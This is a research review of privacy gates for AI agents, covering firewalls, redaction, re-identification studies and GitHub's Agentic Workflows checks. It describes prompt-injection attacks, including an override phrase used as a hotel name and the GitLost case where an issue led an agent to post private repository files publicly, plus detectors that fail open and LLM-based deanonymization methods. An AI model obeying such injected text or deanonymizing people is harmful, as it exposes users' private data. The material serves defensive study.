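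Without protection, GPT-5 revealed the targeted detail in 84.68% of the privacy attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 37.91%, but it also completed less of the user's task. *Loose Lips* (2026) found the same link between ability and leakage in 4,410 dialogues between pairs of agents. Reasoning models leaked more than others, and their leakage grew up to threefold as conversations lengthened from one turn to six. This favours a gate that releases a fixed set of facts once, because follow-up questions can't extract more from it.

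### A gate on each side of the assistant

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues (2025), in *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks*, surround the assistant with two gates, which they call firewalls. The first handles incoming messages and has a separate schema for each domain. The travel schema contains fields such as a star rating from 1 to 5, a price, a pair of dates and a choice of room types. Each message goes through three steps:

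1. A language model converts the outside agent's message into named fields.
2. A verifier drops every field that the schema does not contain and every value of the wrong type or outside the permitted list or range.
3. Program code replaces any remaining free text, such as a hotel's name, with a handle like hotel_1. When the assistant replies, the code puts the name back.

In one example, a travel agent recommends two hotels in Berlin, asks who the user works for, because many companies have discounts, and asks about the user's budget. The converting model produces a field for the employer's name, and the verifier drops it because the schema has no such field. The budget question reaches the assistant only as a "yes" in a field meant for it. A hotel called "ignore previous instructions" would reach the assistant as hotel_3. An attacker who hijacks the converting model can therefore only put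 false values into permitted fields.

The second firewall generalises the user's own data. Whenever the assistant looks something up, a separate model receives the raw result and a set of rules, and rewrites the result to follow the rules. This model never sees the outside agent's messages, or even the assistant's query. Abdelnabi and colleagues illustrate it with a family planning a holiday:

| In the user's records | What the assistant receives |
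|---|---|
| Carlos Silva, 45, managing director at TechCorp; his wife Maria, 42; their children Ana, 16, and Pedro, 12 | Two adults, one teenager and one child |
| 47 Rue de la Paix, 75002 Paris | Departing from the Paris area |
| Budget of €8,000; recently spent €3,000 on golf clubs | Budget of €8,000 |
| Carlos is allergic to strawberries; Maria needs wheelchair access | One traveller has a strawberry allergy; wheelchair access required |
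| Carlos has medical check-ups on 10 and 12 June | Not available on 10 and 12 June |
| Passport number and expiry date | Nothing |

The travel agent needs the dates of the check-ups but not the reason for them, so a gate that can only pass or block the information is not enough. Abdelnabi and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining details, taken together, could still identify the family.

Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the schemas and the rules from transcripts of earlier conversations involving two of the four users in each domain. It derived the schemas from harmless conversations only, since transcripts of attacks might have added fields such as a full medical history. It derived the rules by comparing harmless conversations with attacks to learn what sharing is acceptable. The rules worked nearly as well for the other two users. On travel tasks with GPT-5, privacy attacks succeeded 9.09% of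 the time against those two users and 6.36% of the time against the users whose transcripts had shaped the rules.

A small model trained for the job may be well suited to applying the rules. *Minim* (2026) trained a sanitiser to run on the user's side and decide which elements of a screen an agent should see. The sanitiser kept about 12% of the elements, while general-purpose models with a suitable prompt kept 26% to 35% and retained only slightly more of what the task needed. Much of what the sanitiser removed was clutter, but it also leaked the smallest amount of sensitive material.

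### Why the data should shrink before the assistant sees it

Abdelnabi and colleagues placed the second firewall ahead of the assistant because the outside agent has already influenced anything the assistant writes. *AgentSecBench* makes the argument more formally. A warning in the prompt leaves the secret in the model's context, so safety depends on how the model behaves. If code has removed every copy of the secret, the model can reveal it only by generating the same text by chance.

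*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* tested an agent that held personal data and had to guard it. A strict prompt told the agent to verify identities and obtain consent whenever somebody requested information. Earlier attacks had extracted only 1.9% to 3.0% of the sensitive items, but new attacks that did not look like requests for information extracted between 43.8% and 75.6%. In one, the attacker asked the agent to tidy a shared page about a man's health by deleting the entries that did not match its records, and the remaining entries revealed the truth.

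The same paper shows that a later check can also work if it is isolated from the conversation. Its defence, FlowSeal, uses a separate model to compare outgoing messages with the protected records, and this model never receives the attacker's text. Leakage fell to between 0% and 3.3%. But FlowSeal blocks anything derived from a protected record unless the owner consents, so it does not address the harder problem of deciding how much detail is acceptable. The paper also compares FlowSeal with a version of the dual-firewall design that has its data-generalising half switched off, so the comparison is weak evidence about the full design.

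### Results on 864 attacks

Abdelnabi and colleagues ran ConVerse with and without the firewalls. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded across all three domains.

| Assistant's model | Privacy attacks, without and with firewalls | Security attacks, without and with firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 84.68% and 10.20% | 60.39% and 3.42% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 72.89% and 16.77% | 10.66% and 4.19% |
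| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.91% and 10.18% | 23.87% and 1.02% |

These are large reductions, and the plans the assistants produced got slightly better ratings with the firewalls on. The researchers suggest that seeing less clutter and sales talk helped the assistants. In the privacy tests, though, the share of the required parts of the plan that GPT-5 completed fell from 96.55% to 91.49%. The attacks were also ConVerse's own, and none specifically targeted the firewalls. The verifier should still work against new wording, but attackers who probe the learned rules for gaps might get past them.

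To see what each firewall contributed, the researchers tested them separately with GPT-5 on the travel tasks:

| Protection | Privacy attacks that succeeded | Security attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.51% | 55.32% |
| Generalising the user's data | 29.33% | 30.77% |
| Converting incoming messages | 20.67% | 1.09% |
| Both | 7.77% | 3.26% |

Converting the messages protected privacy better than generalising the data did, because many requests for private details had no field in the schema and never reached the assistant. The conversion also accounted for nearly all the protection against security attacks; the difference between 1.09% and 3.26% is within the margin of error.

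The 29.33% figure is probably the most relevant one for the support agent. With only the data firewall in place, the outside agent could still persuade the assistant to reveal whatever it held, so the figure roughly measures how much private detail remained after generalisation. In a public bug report, any detail that remains is at risk of publication, and the gate has no outside requests to block.

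### Generalisation against pass-or-block

Abdelnabi and colleagues also adapted AirGapAgent to ConVerse. A model judged in advance whether each item in the user's records was relevant to the trip, and the item then passed whole or not at all. With GPT-5 and two of the travel users, the attacks succeeded as follows:

| Targeted data | AirGapAgent adaptation | Both firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| Useful to the task | 76.2% | 23.8% |
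| Related but private | 66.7% | 4.2% |
| Unrelated | 64.6% | 0% |
| All privacy attacks | 67.3% | 5.5% |

The comparison exaggerates the advantage of generalising. The firewalls also converted incoming messages, and the AirGapAgent adaptation did not. It is fairer to compare the adaptation's 67.3% with the 29.33% from the test of the data firewall alone, although that test covered all four travel users. The adaptation also gave its minimiser a broad description of the trip, covering activities, restaurants, preferences and insurance, and broad descriptions were already a known weakness of AirGapAgent. The two users in the comparison were also the ones whose transcripts had shaped the firewalls' rules. Generalising still looks clearly better for records that mix useful and private details.

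The 23.8% is also imprecise, because it represents only about five successes. The percentages in the table fit a total of 110 privacy attacks, 21 of which targeted useful data. Most of the remaining leaks involved useful data, probably because the assistant has to share something about these items and can easily share too much.

### What still got through

The researchers read all the attacks that beat both firewalls. In most of the privacy failures, the learned rule was too permissive and let the assistant share the right kind of information in too much detail. For example, the assistant mentioned rock climbing and scuba diving where "high-risk adventure activities" would have been enough, or gave an exact sum instead of a range.

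Other leaks came from free text inside permitted fields. The rules allowed a claim history because an insurer can reasonably ask about recent claims. But the user's record named particular equipment and amounts in its descriptions of the claims, so those details passed through too. The support agent could fail in the same way if a rule allowed "the relevant lines of the log" and one of those lines contained the key.

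Li and Xu found the same problem with ToolMinimize, which rewrites an agent's tool calls before they are sent. The basic version treats the body of an email as necessary because email tools require one, so it leaves every private detail in it. In one test of 21 emails and messages, an extra model that checks each detail against the user's request removed all the unnecessary details it was shown. But it can check only the details that the detector has found, and the basic detector found only 43.5% of direct identifiers such as phone numbers and email addresses. Adding a tool that recognises names raised this to 73.9%. ToolMinimize's reported reductions of 81% to 92% in "privacy cost" are calculated only from the details it detected, so they overstate the protection.

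Their results nevertheless support rewriting over blocking. A checker that blocked any call carrying highly sensitive data to an outside service left only 3% of 60 scenarios with usable tool calls. ToolMinimize kept all the calls valid in form, though a valid call may not return a useful result. When the researchers ran 20 scenarios against simulated services, 16 worked as before. The other four were map requests from which ToolMinimize had removed the address the user wanted to find.

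About three quarters of the security failures in the dual-firewall test were valid but unwanted offers, mostly in insurance. The outside agent proposed a real product at a real price, the verifier correctly accepted it, and the assistant bought something the user did not need. A schema cannot prevent this because it does not record what the user wants. In the remaining cases, the assistant made a mistake without prompting from outside. For example, when asked to tell a manager that the user would be away, it included details of the holiday.

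### Who decides that something leaked

GPT-5 judged all of these outcomes, including those of assistants running on GPT-5. For each attack, it compared the conversation with a prepared list of private passages and, where the data was useful to the task, with an acceptable coarser version. This is easier than judging a conversation from scratch. Abdelnabi and colleagues say that ConVerse gives stable results with different judges, but the agreement figures in its appendix cover models' ratings of hotels, insurance plans and other options, not their detection of leaks. *Say Something Else* (2026) offers better support from a different test, in which several judging models agreed closely about leakage, scoring 0.82 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement.

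Models can agree on what counts as a leak even when the standard they apply is questionable. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) describes a woman having chemotherapy whose friends are planning a hike. It lists "health considerations that limit activity intensity" as an acceptable way to explain her needs, but gives "She has medical reasons for needing lighter activity" as an example of a partial leak. The two statements reveal almost the same thing. Since most of the dual-firewall design's privacy failures were disputes over the level of detail, its exact leak rate depends heavily on how much detail is judged acceptable.

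### When saying nothing is better

Wang and Jiang also found that teaching agents to generalise sensitive facts can backfire. They gave eight models privacy instructions that included acceptable phrases to use in place of those facts. Agents stated private facts outright much less often, but began to hint at facts they would otherwise not have mentioned. The overall leakage rate, which includes hints, fell only from 36% to 32% in conversations between two parties, and rose from 11% to 13% in larger groups.

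These agents held the full data and only instructions restrained them, so the result does not contradict the evidence for generalising data before the assistant sees it. It does suggest caution about what to generalise. A gate that turns "organ builder" into "craftsperson" still leaves the support agent's action phase something to write about the customer's trade, which deleting the trade would prevent. A gate should therefore delete the details the task does not need and generalise only the rest.

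### Poisoned records and false values

One of the two threats that Abdelnabi and colleagues exclude from their tests is an outside agent putting false information into valid fields, such as an invented price or rating. They regard this as ordinary fraud, but concede that their design may make it harder to notice by removing the suspicious sales talk. They suggest checking values against trusted sources and flagging implausible ones, such as €30 a night for a five-star hotel in central Paris.

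They also assume that the user's own records contain no planted instructions. This assumption fails for the support agent, because the customer has pasted a stranger's forum advice into her ticket. The generalising model would read the planted text and might follow an instruction in it to keep the key. Nothing would then catch the mistake, because the data firewall can output free text and, unlike the firewall for incoming messages, has no verifier behind it.

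The support company could avoid this by treating the ticket as an incoming message. One model would convert the ticket into a few fields for a verifier to check. A separate model, which never sees the ticket, would generalise the account record. Code would remove the key from the log before any model read it.

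## Re-identification studies of what remains after redaction

Code can remove a customer's key from a log only if it can find the key. Redaction tools reliably detect some kinds of sensitive text but rarely detect others. Even when a tool removes every name and number, the remaining details may identify the person they describe.

### How redaction tools find sensitive text

The simplest tools look for patterns. A short rule can find an email address by its @ sign and domain, or a US social security number by its nine digits in groups of three, two and four. Some numbers also have a built-in check. The last digit of a payment card number, for example, is calculated from the others, so a tool can rule out nine in ten random numbers of the right length. But a real card number with one mistyped digit also fails this check and stays in the text.

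Access keys are easy to find if the issuer starts each one with the same few characters. Without such a prefix, the support customer's 128-bit key is 32 letters and digits, and looks the same as many harmless strings in software logs, such as file fingerprints. A rule that removed every such string would also remove clues the developers need. If the company holds a copy of the key, its code can search for that exact string, but it would miss a key that the log had split across two lines.

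Names don't follow a pattern, so tools use entity recognition, in which a model trained on labelled text identifies the words that name a person, place or organisation. Presidio, a free tool from Microsoft, combines pattern matching with an entity recogniser from the spaCy software library. A general-purpose language model can also do the whole job if its prompt lists what to look for.

A redaction tool can replace the text it removes with asterisks, a more general term, a realistic false value or a placeholder such as PERSON_1. *Redacting Personal Data* (2026) compares four designs that all use consistent placeholders, so the same person has the same label throughout. Consistent labels keep the text readable, but they also let a reader collect every remaining fact about PERSON_1.

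### What the tools miss

In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) tested Presidio and a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on invented personal details. The details appeared in 100 tidy examples and 560 messy ones, which had typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. The table shows the share of details that each tool missed.

| Detail | Presidio, tidy text | Presidio, messy text | Qwen, tidy text | Qwen, messy text |
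|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names of people | 3.3% | 4.9% | 26.7% | 22.3% |
| Places | 27.5% | 54.3% | 6.2% | 52.9% |
| Phone numbers | 20.0% | 23.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Card numbers | 10.0% | 30.0% | 0% | 45.7% |
| Email addresses | 0% | 4.8% | 0% | 6.2% |
| Social security numbers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7.8% |

Some of these rates are probably too high. The software that generated the test data invented town names such as "Kellieborough", which are harder to recognise than real ones. Qwen often labelled card numbers as social security numbers, which counted as a miss, although a redaction tool would mask the number under either label. But the test was lenient in giving a tool credit for finding any part of a detail, even if the rest stayed visible. Qwen also produced unusable output for 2.5% of the messy examples. A gate that uses a language model to find personal data should block the action when this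 happens (fail closed).

*REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, includes details that people give indirectly. Presidio found only 2% of partial mentions and 7% of disguised ones. It found 7% of the most sensitive items, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, so even the better models missed about a quarter of them. The exact figures for these items are uncertain because the benchmark's checks showed little agreement on which items were the most sensitive, but the gap between Presidio and the two models is very large.

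Tools also miss types of data they aren't configured to detect. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports a test in which a rival tool found 32 access keys and 197 street addresses, all outside Presidio's scope. Presidio also removed too much. It flagged every date as a date of birth, so only about half of those labels were correct. This could be a problem in software logs, where nearly every line may start with a date.

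Better detectors would reduce these errors, but *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that no detector can guarantee privacy in free text. Whether a sentence is private depends on its context, so nobody can fully specify what to remove.

### How harmless details identify a customer

The support customer's account record illustrates the problem. Suppose the company has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 1 in 50 live in her region, 1 in 200 share her trade and 1 in 10 have her plan. The share for organ builders would really be much smaller. If these details are independent of one another, the number of customers who match all three is

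1,000,000 × 1/50 × 1/200 × 1/10 = 10.

If 1 in 60 customers signed up in the same month as she did, the expected number of others who match all four details falls to about 0.17. There is then about an 85% chance that nobody else matches, so a bug report with these details would probably match only her.

The independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. If a trade association in Brittany had recommended the software in March 2025, several organ builders might have joined that month. If organ builders rarely bought the Business plan, there would be even fewer matches.

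Region, trade, plan and sign-up month are quasi-identifiers. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) cites the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney's finding that postcode, date of birth and gender were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Sweeney's 2002 remedy, k-anonymity, requires each record in a table to be indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others. With k = 20, each person's visible details must match those of at least 19 others.

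The support company could reach such a threshold by omitting or generalising details. The table is based on the assumption that 1 in 20 customers are craftspeople of some kind and 1 in 5 signed up in any given year.

| Details in the report | Expected number of other customers who match |
|---|---|
| Region, trade, plan and month | 0.17 |
| Region, trade and plan | 10 |
| Region, "craftsperson", plan and year | 20 |
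| Region, plan and month | 33 |
| Plan | 100,000 |

A gate with access to the customer database would not need the independence assumption, because ordinary code could count the actual matches before releasing a report.

A large group may not protect its members if they all have the same sensitive attribute, as Staab, Vero and colleagues (2024) describe in *Language Models are Advanced Anonymizers*. If 20 patients are indistinguishable in a hospital's table but all have the same disease, anyone who knows that a friend is among them learns the friend's diagnosis. Counting customers can also overstate the protection, because an outsider could start from a public directory of organ builders in Brittany, which may list few people.

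Free text is harder to protect than a table because the same fact can be worded in many ways. Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, give this as a reason k-anonymity is hard to apply to text. A k-anonymity count also covers only the details that the designer recognised as quasi-identifiers.

### Inferring what the text does not state

A reader can sometimes work out a detail that the writer never mentions. *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a commuter who complains about waiting for a "hook turn". The complaint contains no place name for an entity recogniser to remove, but GPT-4 correctly concluded that the commuter lived in Melbourne, where drivers use this manoeuvre.

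The researchers collected comments from 520 users of the discussion site Reddit and labelled personal attributes such as location, age and income by hand. They gave GPT-4 only the comments, and its first guess matched the human label 85.5% of the time. This figure covers only the attributes that the researchers could label with reasonable confidence. The 1,066 labels represent about a quarter of the possible combinations of user and attribute.

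A commercial tool from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, removed locations, ages, organisations, dates and other details from the text. GPT-4's accuracy at inferring location fell from about 86% to 55%. A blind guess at somebody's home city would rarely be right, so most of the remaining accuracy must come from clues left in the text. Redaction worked best on attributes that users had stated plainly, where accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9%. For attributes that the labellers had to infer by reasoning about the text, accuracy fell only from 77.9% to 64.2%.

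For other attributes, blind guessing is a strong baseline. In a separate test on unredacted tweets, GPT-4 correctly identified the author's gender for 1,715 of 1,900 users, or about 90%. Half of the users were men and half women, so guessing would have scored 50%. A gate's designer should also compare a model's accuracy with that of blind guessing, since the model may guess correctly about a customer without using anything in the report.

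### Finding a person's record with a few known facts

The Reddit test measures what a stranger can infer. Xin and colleagues designed their attack around someone who may already know something about the person, such as a colleague or neighbour. Their attacker has a full set of redacted records and three facts about one person, worded differently from the original record. A search model looks for the record that best matches each fact, and the attack selects the record matched most often.

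The tests used MedQA, a set of patient descriptions from American medical exam questions, and real conversations with ChatGPT. Before redaction, the attacker found the right record 92% of the time in MedQA and 97% of the time in the conversations. After redaction by Azure's tool, those rates fell to 79% and 82%. A random pick from the smaller of MedQA's two parts, which has 1,273 records, would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

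The researchers also report that Azure's tool left 74% of the information in MedQA exposed. By the same measure, the original text exposed only 85%, because the attacker did not always find the right record and the model that compared the records was imperfect. Much of the 74% consists of symptoms and test results, which a doctor would want the record to keep. The tool was built to remove identifiers, so the figure mainly shows how little removing them protects the rest of a record once somebody has found it.

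### From a redacted text to a name

Lermen and colleagues tried to identify people, including some of the 125 scientists who had discussed their use of AI in interviews that Anthropic published with identifying details removed. The researchers took 33 interviews that mentioned past research and gave profiles drawn from them to an agent that could search the web. The agent named the right person for 9 interviews and the wrong person for 2, and gave no answer for the rest. The researchers judged the answers themselves because nobody could confirm the identities with the participants.

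A larger test used 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners also had accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum. Given a LinkedIn profile, the attacker had to find the same person among about 89,000 forum accounts, from which the researchers had removed names and links. One language model summarised each account, a search selected the 100 most similar summaries, and further models chose the best match and rated their confidence in it. When the attacker answered only if it was confident enough to be right 99% of the time, it found 45.1% of the people. An older method based on lists of attributes such as cities and employers found 0.1%, and a random pick would be right about once in 89,000 tries.

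These forum users had all linked to their own LinkedIn profiles, so they were probably less careful about privacy than most. Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their success rate may therefore be too high. Their attacker also knew that every person had an account on the list.

In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) generated 822 artificial interviews based on the public web pages of real people, so that they could check every identification. Agents with web search received an interview and had to name the person. The five best agents identified 47% to 48% of the people. Three models identified between 15% and 28% without search, using only their training data.

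The researchers then tested defences on 143 interviews in which at least one of 12 attackers had already identified the interviewee. Presidio reduced the attackers' average success from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one attacker still succeeded on 85.3% of the interviews. Because of how the interviews were selected, these rates are much higher than they would be for a random sample. Presidio also had little to remove, because the researchers had already taken out people's names. It changed only 0.42% of the characters and left in the combination of a job, a project and a period of time, which was described in ordinary words.

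Telling the agent not to identify anyone reduced average success to 21.6%. This does not protect against strangers, who can write their own prompts. A company might give the instruction to an action phase that can search the web, but it would not be enough. In 37% of the cases where agents withheld the name, it had already appeared in their search results, and in 58% they still described the person in detail.

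### Whether rewriting works better

Language models can also help remove the subtle clues they find. Staab and colleagues' 2024 anonymiser uses two models in a loop. One infers personal attributes from the text and explains its reasoning, and the other rewrites the passages the first relied on. The loop ends when the first model can infer nothing more or after a set number of rounds.

GPT-4 inferred attributes from 426 Reddit profiles with 86.7% accuracy on the original text, 66.3% after Azure redacted it and 41.6% after GPT-4 rewrote it over five rounds. Some of the remaining correct guesses relied on stereotypes, such as assuming that somebody who discusses lipstick is a woman. The main test slightly favours the rewriting method because GPT-4 both guided the rewriting and judged the result.

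In a study with 50 people, the rewritten text scored 0.89 out of 1 for readability and 0.73 for preserving the original meaning, compared with 0.38 and 0.47 for Azure's output, which was full of asterisks. But the rewritten text's score for meaning fell from 0.79 after one round of rewriting to 0.67 after three.

Li, Wen and Li (2026) ran a harder test in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, using 53 real interviews from Anthropic's collection in which an agent had already identified the interviewee. They processed each interview with several methods, including their own system, AURA, and had three models with web search try to identify the person again. The ranges in the table cover the results for these three models. The last column shows how much of the information about the interviewees' backgrounds and views another model could still recover.

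| Method | People identified, out of 53 | Information kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 95.6% |
| One rewrite with detailed instructions | 23 to 33 | 96.5% |
| One rewrite with brief instructions | 11 to 18 | 87.0% |
| Staab and colleagues' anonymiser | 10 to 12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0 to 7 | 72.0% to 76.1% |
| Random word changes, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |

Staab and colleagues' anonymiser looks for eight fixed attributes, such as age and occupation. AURA first uses a model with web search to find any other details in the interview that could identify the person, such as an unusual project. It then masks the risky passages, writes several replacements for each and picks the version that reveals least. When the researchers limited AURA to the same eight attributes, attackers identified between 3 and 14 people, so most of the gain in privacy seems to come from the wider search for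 identifying details.

Rewriting therefore lowers the risk, but it also loses some of the text's meaning. The table also suggests that simply asking a model to anonymise a text is unreliable. Attackers identified about twice as many people when the model had detailed instructions, which listed what to preserve as well as what to change, as when it had brief ones.

The protection is much weaker against somebody who already knows a few facts about the person. Xin and colleagues tested the same anonymiser with three rounds of rewriting. Their attacker, given three facts, still found the right record 54% of the time in MedQA and 65% in the ChatGPT conversations.

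Deleting identifying passages may work better than rewording them. Wen and Li trained a small model on records of successful attacks to mark risky passages. Deleting those passages reduced average identification to 35.1%, compared with 48.4% for rewording them. Replacing personal details with plausible false ones reduced it to 34.2%, but false details in a bug report could mislead the developers. These results strengthen the case for deleting details that the task does not need.

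### How far this applies to an agent's report

None of these studies tested the summaries that an analysis phase writes. They used forum posts, interviews, conversations with a chatbot and exam questions about patients, most of them much longer and more personal than a bug report. Wen and Li's artificial interviews contain about 800 words from each interviewee. People are much easier to match when the text has more detail. When Lermen and colleagues matched people across Reddit's film communities, they found 3.1% of those who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more, with 90% of the answers correct in each case. A report with a component, a severity and a version number gives an attacker very little to match.

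The people in these studies were also unusually easy to find. Li and colleagues searched 1,250 interviews to get their 53, about 4% of the total. Most customers do not have a published research project or a detailed public career profile.

Support reports, however, carry their own re-identification risks. The customer may have described the same fault on a public forum under her own name, and an unusual error message would then lead to her post. A competitor or former colleague might already know her trade and region. The studies are good evidence that removing names is not enough when a report contains a paragraph about the customer, but their exact success rates are poor estimates for short reports with fixed fields.

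### Several harmless reports that identify someone together

A gate that checks each report separately can miss a disclosure spread across several. Suppose one bug report mentions the customer's region and plan, which about 2,000 customers share. A later report about the same fault mentions her trade and sign-up month, which about 83 share. Each report would pass a rule requiring at least 50 matches. But anyone who realises that both concern the same customer has all four original details, which probably identify her.

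*Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, calls this composition and considers it the kind of disclosure that checks on individual steps address least. Such checks can fail completely. For example, one message might contain a random digit, and another the last digit of the sum of that digit and a secret one. Neither message reveals anything about the secret on its own, but together they reveal it exactly. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly argues that, in a chain of agents, limiting what each agent's output reveals about its own secrets does not limit the leakage of the whole chain. Limits on capacity are safer in this respect because the limits on individual steps add up to a limit on the whole chain.

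In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) used 119 invented scenarios to test whether an attacker can infer private facts by combining data from several agents. Each agent holds one table that is harmless on its own. In one scenario, one table links customer numbers to names, another links them to purchases, and a third covers insurance claims. An attacker who questions all the agents can work out that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, has bought equipment to monitor his heart.

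Agents that simply reasoned step by step about each question stopped the attacker in 31.1% of the sensitive scenarios when they ran on Qwen3-32B and in 70.5% on GPT-5. The researchers gave the attacker a correct plan for combining the answers. A real attacker would have to work out the plan and so should do worse.

The agents did much better when they shared a record of earlier questions and answers and any agent could veto a reply. They then stopped the attacker in 86.5% of the scenarios with Qwen3-32B and 88.0% with GPT-5, and still let through about as many harmless requests as before. But they also had a list of the combinations they needed to protect, which in practice somebody would have to write.

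A gate could use the same idea by storing which details it has released about each customer and each fault. Before releasing another report, it would count the customers who match both the stored details and the new ones. For the two bug reports, the count would fall from 2,000 to one, and the gate would hold back the second report. The company would have to protect this record, since it links every anonymous report to a customer. The record also covers only what the gate has released, so it would not include a comment that the customer may add to the public tracker under her own name.

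## Gates in deployed systems and reports of their failures

Some companies already use gates on real work. GitHub has published a detailed description of the checks behind its Agentic Workflows, and in July 2026 a security firm demonstrated an attack that got past them. Some other vendors let agents pass work to each other with no gate, and one removed a protection that had made its agents less accurate.

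### How a request becomes a public comment

A GitHub repository holds a project's code. If the project is public, outsiders can usually report a problem by opening an issue. A team can write a workflow in plain language that tells an agent what to do with each issue, such as answering it, and GitHub's compiler turns this text into a sequence of jobs with fixed permissions. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes the sequence:

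1. An event starts the workflow, such as somebody assigning the issue to a developer. Program code checks that whoever caused the event has sufficient permission, then cleans the text of the issue.
2. The agent reads the issue and the repository. It can't change anything on GitHub, so it adds structured requests to a queue, such as a request to post a particular comment.
3. When the agent has finished, program code searches the files it leaves behind for known secrets and masks them.
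4. A language model with a different prompt inspects the queue and decides whether it is safe.
5. Program code checks each request against limits set by the workflow's author, cleans its text and carries it out with a separate write permission.

GitHub designed this system assuming that the agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. The system keeps the language model's credentials in a separate container, and a firewall limits which websites the agent can contact. No model acts after the gate, so the main remaining risk is disclosure. Text in the queue may go straight onto a public page.

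### Checks that run as ordinary code

GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) sets the order of the checks in step 5. The code first tests whether a request fits its schema. It then counts the requests of each kind and rejects all of that kind if the agent has made more than the author allows. Next, it cleans the text, removes links to websites outside the author's approved list, if there is one, and checks the target repository. A request reaches GitHub only if it passes every stage.

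According to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, a workflow with permission to comment can by default post only one comment per run, on the issue that started it. Workflow authors can relax these limits and even let the agent choose the repository.

An agent can attach a file to an issue by giving the file's location. A server without write permission reads the file, refuses locations where credentials are usually stored, and passes on only the contents. If the job with write permission opened the location itself, a hijacked agent could make it attach a file full of passwords.

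The secret-removal code looks for the exact values of secrets that the workflow itself uses, such as its access tokens. GitHub also scans for text that resembles a credential, but rates this as only moderately effective because unfamiliar formats get through. In the support agent's case, the customer's key comes from her log file and would not be on the workflow's list of secrets, so both checks could miss it if it has no recognisable prefix. None of the documented code checks looks for quasi-identifiers, so the report could also include her region and trade. The planted request to send a copy to an outside address would fail because the agent has no way to send email.

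The gate also has a very large capacity, because the text of a new issue can contain up to 65,000 characters. With 95 printable characters, this is about 427,000 bits, enough for more than 3,300 128-bit keys. Cleaning the text would reduce the capacity somewhat, but not enough to matter.

The same product can be much stricter if a workflow's author limits it to adding labels from a fixed list. With eight permitted labels in any combination, there are 256 possible results, so each run can reveal at most 8 bits, apart from what its timing reveals. By default, the code rejects labels that don't already exist, which stops the agent from writing messages as new labels. A label request may also contain a free-text explanation, which the author would have to forbid. These restrictions would suit a workflow that sorts issues but not one that answers them.

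### A detector that runs on the agent's own model

The model in step 4 receives the queued requests, any proposed code changes and the workflow's original instructions. It checks for signs of prompt injection, secrets leaked in the output and malicious code changes, answering yes or no for each. A single "yes" stops the workflow. By default, the detector uses the same AI engine as the agent, according to GitHub's documentation. Workflow authors can choose another engine, add conventional security scanners or turn the detector off.

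Wording that fooled the agent may also fool a detector that uses the same engine. The Sanitizer worked well against standard attacks even when it shared a small model with the agent, so a shared engine doesn't make a detector useless. But adaptive attacks often beat the Sanitizer, and there is no reason to expect GitHub's detector to be an exception. The detector's documentation gives neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate.

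The detector also has access only to the files the agent leaves behind, not to the repositories, so it may be unable to detect that a paragraph in a comment came from a private document.

### What happens when the detector gives no verdict

A gate that fails closed blocks the agent's requests if its detector crashes, loses its network connection or returns nothing. GitHub promised this behaviour in its April 2026 documentation. The June version still included the promise and added a category of warnings that let a request proceed subject to human review.

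The product has not always worked that way. On 12 July 2026, the detector for a workflow in GitHub's own repository "failed to produce results", but the workflow still opened a pull request, a proposed code change that somebody can review and merge. GitHub's *feat* (2026), a discussion page for another code change, shows the warning that the workflow posted. By default, the workflow continues after such a failure and adds a warning and a label asking for review, but a setting controls this behaviour.

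This default is reasonable for pull requests, which do not affect the main code until somebody merges them. It is much less suitable for comments, which are public as soon as they appear, so a later review cannot undo the disclosure. The warning was also misleading because its heading reported that the detector had found a threat when the detector had not given a verdict. Developers who see this often may learn to ignore it. Anyone using the product to publish text should change the setting so that a failed detector blocks the request.

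GitHub's documents conflict on other points too. The October specification rules out wildcards in the list of permitted repositories, whereas *Safe Outputs* explains how to use them. The June page on detection first states that changing a sensitive file, such as one that controls how the software is built, makes the request fail, but later lists a pull request with a demand for review as the default. Documentation for a fast-changing product often falls behind, but these conflicts leave companies unsure which rule their gate follows.

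The specification also rates many protections as "High" or "Medium" in effectiveness, but these ratings are the designers' judgements and it gives no measurements to support them. One of the automated tests it describes checks only that the code calls a cleaning function, so separate tests have to establish whether the function removes anything harmful. Vendor documents like these are much better evidence of what a gate should do than of how well it works.

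### GitLost

In *GitLost*, Levi describes how researchers at Noma Security got one of these workflows to publish a private file. The workflow ran in a public repository and started whenever somebody assigned an issue. It could post a comment in reply and read other repositories in the same organisation, including private ones.

The researchers opened an issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive after a customer meeting. It mixed ordinary questions with one about the contents of a file in a private repository. An automation assigned the issue, which started the workflow. The agent fetched the README files (introductory documents) from one public and one private repository and posted both in a public comment. The attacker needed no account in the organisation and no technical skill.

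Levi tried many variations and found that adding one innocuous linking word made the model rephrase its answer when it should have refused. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) quotes a reader who saw this as a weakness in the boundary between what the guardrail allows and what it blocks, since the request itself had not changed. This agrees with the experiments on adaptive attacks, in which rewording an attack was often enough for it to succeed.

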